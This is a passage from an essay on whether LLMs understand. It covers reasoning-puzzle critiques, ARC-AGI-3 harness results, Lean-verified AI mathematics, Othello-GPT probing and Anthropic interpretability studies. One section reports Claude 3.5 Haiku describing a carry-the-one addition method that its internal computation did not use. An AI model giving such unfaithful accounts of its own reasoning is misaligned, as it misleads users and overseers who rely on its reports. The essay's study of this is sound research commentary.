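Some critics of LLMs took the results as proof that reasoning models are stochastic parrots. Lawsen (2025) blames the tests instead in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. His best point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the original study included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs and reply that the models were already failing at three.

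Lawsen also argues that the models ran into real or perceived limits on the length of their answers. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At his estimate of about 10 tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, but the models could write up to 64,000. He concedes that the failures come well before the limit and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have. Such a misjudgment can't explain wrong moves near the start, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

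Long solutions are also unforgiving. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time. It will then complete 31 moves without an error about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only about 8% of the time:

$$0.99^{31}\approx 0.73,\qquad 0.99^{255}\approx 0.08$$

A steady rate of slips would therefore look like a sudden collapse, even if the model understood the puzzle equally well at every size. But a steady rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which is odd if each move carries the same small risk.

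Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still struggled from about eight disks on, so long answers were not its only difficulty. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth within the rules without getting closer to a solution.

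On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeatedly, without separating anyone from his agent. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The model had little trouble with puzzles with a boat for two, although the models in the earlier study had mostly failed at three pairs with such a boat. Evidently, at least one reasoning model could keep track of the rules, even in 2025.

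Lawsen also reported that several models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, but he ran too few trials to give reliable figures. Shojaee and colleagues object to this kind of test because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model might only be reciting one. Lawsen could reply that writing out hundreds of moves tests stamina more than understanding. Both objections seem right. A better test would be to change the rules, for instance by banning direct moves between the two outer pegs, and ask for a program that solves the new puzzle. The standard program moves the largest disk straight from one outer peg to the other, so a model that only recited it would fail. Puzzle books and textbooks also discuss this variant, so a less familiar rule would be better still.

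### What a failure shows

A low score on altered questions can mean that the model doesn't understand, understands only partly, or was tested unfairly. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test again. If the test is unfair, the failure should disappear once they remove the obstacle, as many River Crossing failures did when researchers used solvable puzzles. When the obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested, ignoring this possibility is a form of anthropocentric bias. If the model has no understanding, its score should stay near chance even when the question is clear and the answer is short.

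Most of the results fall between full understanding and none. GPT-4 could do many of the altered tasks, but less well than the original ones, and the models that misapplied concepts still applied them correctly more often than not. "It understands carrying, but mostly in the bases it has seen often" describes such a model better than "it understands addition" or "it understands nothing". Phi-3-mini solved 81% of the ordinary problems but 18% of those with an irrelevant remark, so a description of it would have to credit it with much less understanding.

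Passing an altered test is limited evidence too, because each change rules out only shortcuts that depend on the changed detail. If a model still gets the answer right when the name Oliver is changed to Sophie, it wasn't relying on the name, but it may have been relying on something the researchers left alone.

Suppose someone sees a model solve 81 out of 100 school problems and concludes that it can also handle a problem containing a remark about small kiwis. They have overestimated the model, but because they generalised from the wrong sample of questions, not because of the ELIZA effect.

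### Whether people would do worse too

Most people would also find addition in base 9 harder than ordinary addition. Wu and colleagues raise this objection, but hypothesize that although people may do worse when time is short, they have the competence to adapt if they can take their time and revise. They point to research on how people reason about imaginary situations. Their hypothesis is plausible for carrying at nine instead of ten, but less so for naming the notes of a melody in an unfamiliar key without an instrument.

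Mirzadeh and colleagues likewise say that a schoolchild who understood the maths wouldn't vary so much when only the names change, but they did not test real children. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that their tasks are too hard with examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing. But the test also included 40 posts from a Reddit forum, and it is less obvious that people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would agree on which posts are instances of it.

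We would need human scores on the same items to interpret these drops. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when the problems included an irrelevant remark. To use invented figures, if twelve-year-olds fell only from 90% to 87%, the weakness would be peculiar to the model. If they fell to 60%, the remarks would be misleading people too, and we wouldn't conclude that children can't understand subtraction. The people tested would also need the same instructions and practice as the model, because unequal preparation had made language models look worse than people on nested clauses.

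Shojaee and colleagues do report one real comparison, between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly competition for strong school students. Contestants scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was, if anything, easier, but the models did worse on it. Contamination would explain this, because the 2024 questions and answers had been online for longer and were more likely to be in the training data. The evidence isn't conclusive, since different students sat the two exams and questions that are easier for people may be harder for a model. But the contestants' scores make it less likely that the models did worse simply because the 2025 exam was harder.

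## Results that do not depend on a reader's impression

The ELIZA effect depends on a reader supplying meaning that the program's words lack. Some tests of an LLM don't depend on the reader in this way. If a model writes a program to sort a list, anyone can run the program and check whether the list comes out in order, however confident the comments in the code sound.

Automatic marking doesn't prevent every mistake, though. A machine could have counted Clever Hans's taps and marked his answers correct, even though the horse was responding to his questioner's unintentional cues. A correct answer is strong evidence of competence only if the question is new to the system and contains no accidental clue.

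### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and competitions for AI systems, describes a collection of small video games that no system should be able to prepare for. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. Besides the format for replies, models are told only "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

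In an invented example, one key slides a blue block until it hits something, and the level ends when two blue blocks touch. Pressing the key shows that the block slides, but the player still has to work out what counts as winning. On the next level, the block might also change colour when it crosses a stripe, so the player has to combine a new rule with the old one.

Memorised answers don't help, because the foundation keeps the scored games hidden and requires each one to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The 25 public games share few mechanics with the hidden ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so everyday knowledge, such as that keys open doors, doesn't help either. Luck doesn't help much, since the designers checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the easy first one.

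Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The common claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody has beaten each game, not that a typical person can beat them all.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model took ($a$) compared with a typical successful human ($h$):

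$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model scores 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the human. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human, so a model that finished every level just before that limit would score 4%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it can't have finished many levels.

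In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the second set, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to need far fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

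These scores can't be attributed to a reader's generous interpretation, but they may partly reflect how Astra was trained. The foundation believes that developers' models had effectively trained on its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' number-to-colour code, although its instructions never mentioned it. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of home-made games, the score is partly evidence of a well-practised skill, though Astra would still have had to discover the rules of each hidden game. There is also a small risk of leaks, because the foundation has to send the hidden games through the developer's own service to test a model.

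### The model and the software around it

A *harness* is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for the model. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the conversation when it grows long. Astra's scores on the hidden games were:

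| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also criticises a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had complained about that harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

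The headline "a harness, not the model" goes too far. A player who forgets everything after each move except what she has written on a card will probably do worse than one with a normal memory, but we wouldn't say that memory won the game for the second player. The adapter likewise supplies memory, but no information about how a particular game works. The Standard figures also seem to be an unreliable measure of reasoning, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

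Other software deserves more of the credit for a model's score. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation attributes such gains to handcrafted strategy, so they are partly the researchers' achievement. The adapter helped in nearly all the hidden games, since the average score across them was 99.9%.

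Which score to use depends on what someone wants to judge. A user who says a chatbot understood her usually means the whole product, including its memory, so the adapter score is closer to what she means. A researcher comparing models from different companies needs the same harness for all of them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has harder questions that can be marked just as impersonally. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems with definite answers. OpenAI's own figure for Astra's score on Tier 4, the hardest part, is 98%, though a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct argument.

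A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, does guarantee that the argument is valid, because a computer checks every step. Lean would reject the false proof about odd numbers that ChatGPT offered Hofstadter, however fluent its wording. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a step, but anyone can search for that word. Quartz reports that it does not appear in the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026 for ten long-standing problems.

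On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

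Human readers have to check the other 58% or so, and a wrong proof can convince them. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. It revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

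The manuscripts often made a bad first impression. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Deleting most unsolicited proofs is sensible, but if one of these texts had a sound Lean proof, deleting it would have meant discarding a correct result because it was badly written. That would be the opposite of the ELIZA effect, in which a chatbot's replies impress people more than they should.

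Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in English. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. For instance, one lemma in OpenAI's paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the code can't certify the paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

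The same article describes the claims OpenAI made on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an old assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI published it with a Lean version, and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that outside experts would lead an independent review. Another is a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, which a committee of five physicists is holding back until they are convinced it is correct. Until then, outsiders have good reason to give the first claim much more weight.

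A valid proof from a model may also have been published before. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of open problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The search was useful, but even if all the proofs were sound, it was evidence of skill at finding literature rather than at proving theorems.

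Lean also can't show how much help a model had. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Without the failures, nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model tends to get wrong, though a checked proof is correct regardless of them.

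### Results that checking made less impressive

Much research can't go through a proof checker, because the hard part is deciding what to try and whether the outcome matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research without relying on easily impressed readers. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers on AI, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

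Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional money for computing. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data had changed, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

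The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, so the agents had apparently grasped the questions. But they then dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments and spent less than half of their budget for running the model. When AI reviewing tools criticised a draft, the agents usually added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Anyone who judged them by their first plans or their tidy handling of computers would have expected much better papers.

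Some faults in the two AI-written papers don't depend on anyone's taste. Both ran past the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection. The agents' own AI reviewers also raised many of the graders' objections and never recommended acceptance in their final form of review. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and readers sometimes mark work down for that reason alone. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Two papers are a tiny sample, though a second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Both models are older than Astra, so the test needs repeating.

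Automatic marking can also be wrong. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found flaws in coding benchmarks, which run a model's programs against hidden checks. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, 20 of which have checks that reject correct programs, perhaps because they require a function name that the task never mentions. A perfect programmer would then score about 80. A model's score of 95 would be suspicious, because the model could hardly know the missing names unless the answers had been in its training data.

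More generally, these successes may not carry over to other kinds of task. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do best in fields where they have plenty of background knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Developers can train a model on millions of such answers. The tasks that are easiest to mark without a reader are therefore often the ones models have been best trained on, and a model that proves theorems may still be a poor judge of a novel.

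### Competence without comprehension

A machine that passes an impersonal test might still have only what Dennett called "competence without comprehension." Termites build elaborate mounds, but no termite has a plan of the mound or knows what it is for. A pocket calculator adds correctly without knowing what numbers are. But Dennett thought comprehension came in degrees and was built out of competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that such things lack. So on his view, the phrase can't be used to deny understanding to every machine, however competent it is.

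Scientific American describes a result by Astra in which the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine attributes this step to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". These descriptions are compatible. Many human proofs also join two known ideas, and the difficulty lies in seeing that they fit. A system might see this because it grasps what both papers are about, or it might try a vast number of combinations and keep the one that works. The proof would be equally valid either way, so checking it in Lean can't show how the system found it.

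ARC-AGI-3 provides slightly more evidence because every move in the game counts against the score, so a player who simply tries everything will do badly. Reasoning between moves does not affect the score, so Astra could have searched through thousands of possible moves before making one, but such a search only works if it can predict what each move would do. Astra therefore needed something that served as a working model of the game's rules, and it had to form this after the game began. If understanding is a grasp of connections, having such a model is a large part of understanding a game. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness will say that this leaves out the most important part.

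Astra's notes seem to record such a model. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in a particular order. A note can look insightful without affecting Astra's moves, but the Standard harness lets a researcher test for an effect by changing the notes between turns. If the researcher altered a rule and Astra's next moves followed the altered rule, the notes would be helping to guide its play. If the moves stayed the same, Astra would be relying on something else, perhaps what it could see on the screen.

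## Evidence from inside the models

Anyone can read DOCTOR's script in full, and nothing in it represents what the user is talking about. Shrager notes that Weizenbaum knew ELIZA had no way to assign meaning to a conversation. Weizenbaum hoped that ELIZA would eventually build a model of the user's beliefs and use it to detect contradictions.

An LLM has no script to read, and its strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. But researchers can record the numbers the network computes while it answers a question, change some of them, and see what it outputs. This lets them test whether anything in the LLM represents the situation a user describes, and whether the LLM's answers depend on it. A correct answer about norvane might come from an internal step that represents weight per litre, or just from an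 association between "frozen" and "sinks".

### Reading a board from activations

An LLM processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Nobody assigned these numbers meanings, so researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to predict some property of the situation the text describes from the activations alone.

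In the best-known example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

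Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-type network, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was only a sequence of tokens, each standing for the square where a player put a disc. The researchers gave the network no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another version was trained without any of the games that open with one particular move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%, which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

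They then trained probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and recorded its activations at one layer after the last move.
2. They used an ordinary program to work out whether each square was empty, black or white at that point.
3. They trained a probe on 80% of these examples to predict the squares from the activations.
4. They tested it on the other 20%.

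The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. A powerful probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves, so the same kind of probe was also tested on a network with random parameters, where it got about 26% wrong. Training had therefore put much more information about the board into the activations.

Linear probes, which are simpler, at first got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the activations encode a disc's colour relative to the player, as "mine" or "yours". A linear probe can read the board when researchers train it to predict those labels instead of "black" or "white". So when a probe fails, the network may still have the information in a form that nobody has looked for.

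### Changing the board

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Someone could tell what a cook made for lunch from the stains on her apron, but the stains don't guide her cooking. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used the information about the board by changing the network's activations while it was choosing a move.

They picked one square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe read that disc as black. Each adjustment had the form

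$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the board, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They repeated this at every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers also draw on unaltered activations and would otherwise partly restore the real board.

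Changing a disc's colour makes some moves legal and others illegal. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves the network suggested for the altered board and the legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 tests, on boards that no legal game can reach, changing the activations reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network couldn't have remembered the right moves for these boards, since no game in its training data contained them.

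This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy because the experiment could easily have failed. If the activations were like the stains on the apron, changing them would not have changed the suggestions. Random damage might have changed the suggestions, but it would have been very unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular imaginary board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the result as confirmation that the board representation plays a causal role. Pfungst had similar evidence about Clever Hans once he could make the horse tap 20 by moving his own head.

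Li and colleagues also altered the squares one at a time to see which ones affected a suggested move. In the network trained on random games, these were mostly the squares that made the move legal. In a version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they do to expert players.

Othello-GPT is a problem for the argument that a system trained only on form can't acquire anything beyond form. It was trained only on sequences of moves, yet it developed internal states that track the board. But Othello is an easy case, because the moves completely determine the board. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, by contrast, an octopus overhears messages between two people stranded on separate islands, and those messages leave out most of what is on the islands.

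### A board or a collection of rules

The result seems to hold for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

How such a network works out the board is less clear. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello network's computations amounted to "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game. An invented example is "if the last move was B4, C4 holds an opposing disc and D4 holds a friendly one, then C4 changes colour". Enough of these local rules could cover nearly every position without any general rule about trapped discs.

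The two descriptions are compatible. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow rules, and still describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to find legal moves. But local rules would make the network's knowledge narrower than a person's. A player who knows the rule about trapped discs could use it on a board of 100 squares, whereas a network with separate rules for C4 and D4 would have to learn new ones for the added squares. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the network would have state-of-the-world understanding but not principled understanding.

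Vafa and colleagues tested how readily a network uses the board for a new task. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and then trained networks on a few labelled games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relied on the board should give those sequences the same label. Learning Othello beforehand did not improve this consistency. A transformer that had already learned the game scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one with no earlier training on it scored 0.71.

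Part of the explanation may be that the networks keep only as much of the board as they need to identify legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board matched those on the real one. This shows that a network can use information well for one task without being able to apply it easily to another. The result is consistent with the experiments on Othello-GPT, which measured legal moves.

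### Orbits without gravitation

Vafa and colleagues' main example is astronomy. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It learned to predict planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (where 1 is a perfect fit), even for solar systems it had not seen.

Kepler could also predict orbits, from the geometry of ellipses. Newton explained them with a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

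$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For one set of solar systems, they got $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. Other sets produced other nonsensical formulas. When they gave a different model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

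The network had little need to learn about forces for the original task. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a network could predict their paths by continuing ellipses. A planet's mass also hardly affects its own orbit, so the mass is hard to infer from positions. But even if the network had learned everything except the masses, its predicted forces should have weakened with the square of the distance, and they didn't.

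In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues had coded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network started training with no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, and it never fully learned this. When Liu and colleagues examined its representation of a circular orbit, they found four fuzzy clouds of points. The network couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance without representing distances accurately.

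Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the positions in training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors. Given a long record of past positions, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

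So a transformer can learn something like Newton's law from orbits. But Liu and colleagues had a large advantage because they already knew the law. They restricted the model to a short record of positions because in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two. Nobody would know in advance which restriction to choose for an undiscovered law.

Both studies used networks trained only on positions, whereas an LLM's training text includes Newton's law and many worked problems. The results therefore leave open whether an LLM uses the law when it answers a question about planets. But they show that a network can make nearly perfect predictions without the principle a physicist would use, so accuracy on familiar questions isn't enough to establish what the network has learned.

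### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers have also looked inside commercial LLMs, which are much larger than Othello-GPT. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. Individual neurons in an LLM often respond to several unrelated things, so they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million *features*, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how features in the copy affected one another, then tested their findings by changing the original model's activations.

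The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The copy contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", and a more direct route also contributed.

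Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only been reciting a sentence about Dallas, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

Another prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs on her right side, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't contain the word. DOCTOR, by contrast, could respond only to words the patient had typed. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

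### An explanation that doesn't match the method

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum as roughly 92. Another used a memorised addition table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and combining the two results produced 95.

When asked how it had got this answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

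A user who takes that reply as a report of what happened inside the model is reading too much into it, which is a clear case of the ELIZA effect. She can still believe that the model can add, since 95 is correct. The example is also a reason to be cautious about Claudia's explanation of why it was "glad" that Dawkins had restless legs, because a chatbot can give a sensible account of its own behaviour that has little to do with the cause.

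Most people have memorised the same table, so the table alone doesn't show that the model only recites. The model also uses it in unexpected places. The features for adding 6 and 9 were active when the model was about to give the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers substituted the features for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

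A table of this kind could also explain why some LLMs did so badly in base 9, where many sums end in a different digit than in base 10 and a model would have to override what it had memorised. This is only a guess, because the researchers who tested base 9 used other models and didn't look inside them.

These cases can't show how often LLMs work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, they explain only a small part of what the model computed.

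### Words the model doesn't print

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to list concepts that an LLM is using but hasn't put into words. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model might print now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated the average effect over a thousand prompts:

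$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same or a later token. Applying $J_\ell$ to the activations for a new prompt gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to print, even if it never prints them.

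For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the part of the activations associated with "spider" for the part associated with "ant". They made similar swaps in prompts about a Spanish passage that never named its language.

| Task | Internal change | Answer before | Answer after |
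| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish to French | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish to French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The last row shows why researchers need to intervene as well as read. "Spanish" was on the list during all three tasks about the passage, but changing it did not affect the model's ability to continue in Spanish.

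Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the exchange produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check whether the "ant" activations simply contained a trace of "6", Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. That worked only in later layers, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had the number.

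They also tested whether the same internal change works for different questions. When they replaced France with China inside the model, it gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Some failures may be due to the lens, which can identify only concepts whose names are a single token.

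In another experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest of these word-related components for each token across a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, Sonnet 4.5 failed almost all the questions with an unstated step, but it could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer many multiple-choice questions. Its ordinary text prediction changed much less. So, as sceptics have long warned, fluency doesn't depend on all the internal steps that reasoning needs.

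The altered model might be a better control than ELIZA in user studies, since it writes much more fluently but lacks some of the normal model's abilities. Researchers could have people talk to the altered and normal models without telling them which was which, then compare their ratings of each model's understanding. The control would be imperfect because the alteration also makes the model worse at summaries, translations and sonnets.

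A milder version of the alteration changed how the models wrote about experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used the language of feeling, but after the alteration its writing was detached and mechanical. Its description of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years changed in the same way. The model's vivid language about itself therefore seems to depend partly on a general ability to write about anyone's experience, and a user shouldn't take that language as evidence that the model feels something.

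The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues use the term to compare functions and take no position on whether LLMs have subjective experience. They also concede that a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the model connects the items. The list might be the same for "spiders have eight legs" and "eight spiders have legs".

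Anthropic studied its own models here, so outside checks matter. The company published responses from invited experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the study. They write that Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Such questioning is useful, but it isn't a replication. Outsiders can apply the lens to open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

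### Explaining without explaining away

Weizenbaum remarked that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains it. He had made the point earlier, and more sarcastically, in a 1962 article about a program that played a simple board game. In the article, which Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An observer finds a machine's behaviour intelligent while he can't understand how the machine produces it. When he begins to understand, he feels a little fooled and calls the behaviour "merely mechanical".

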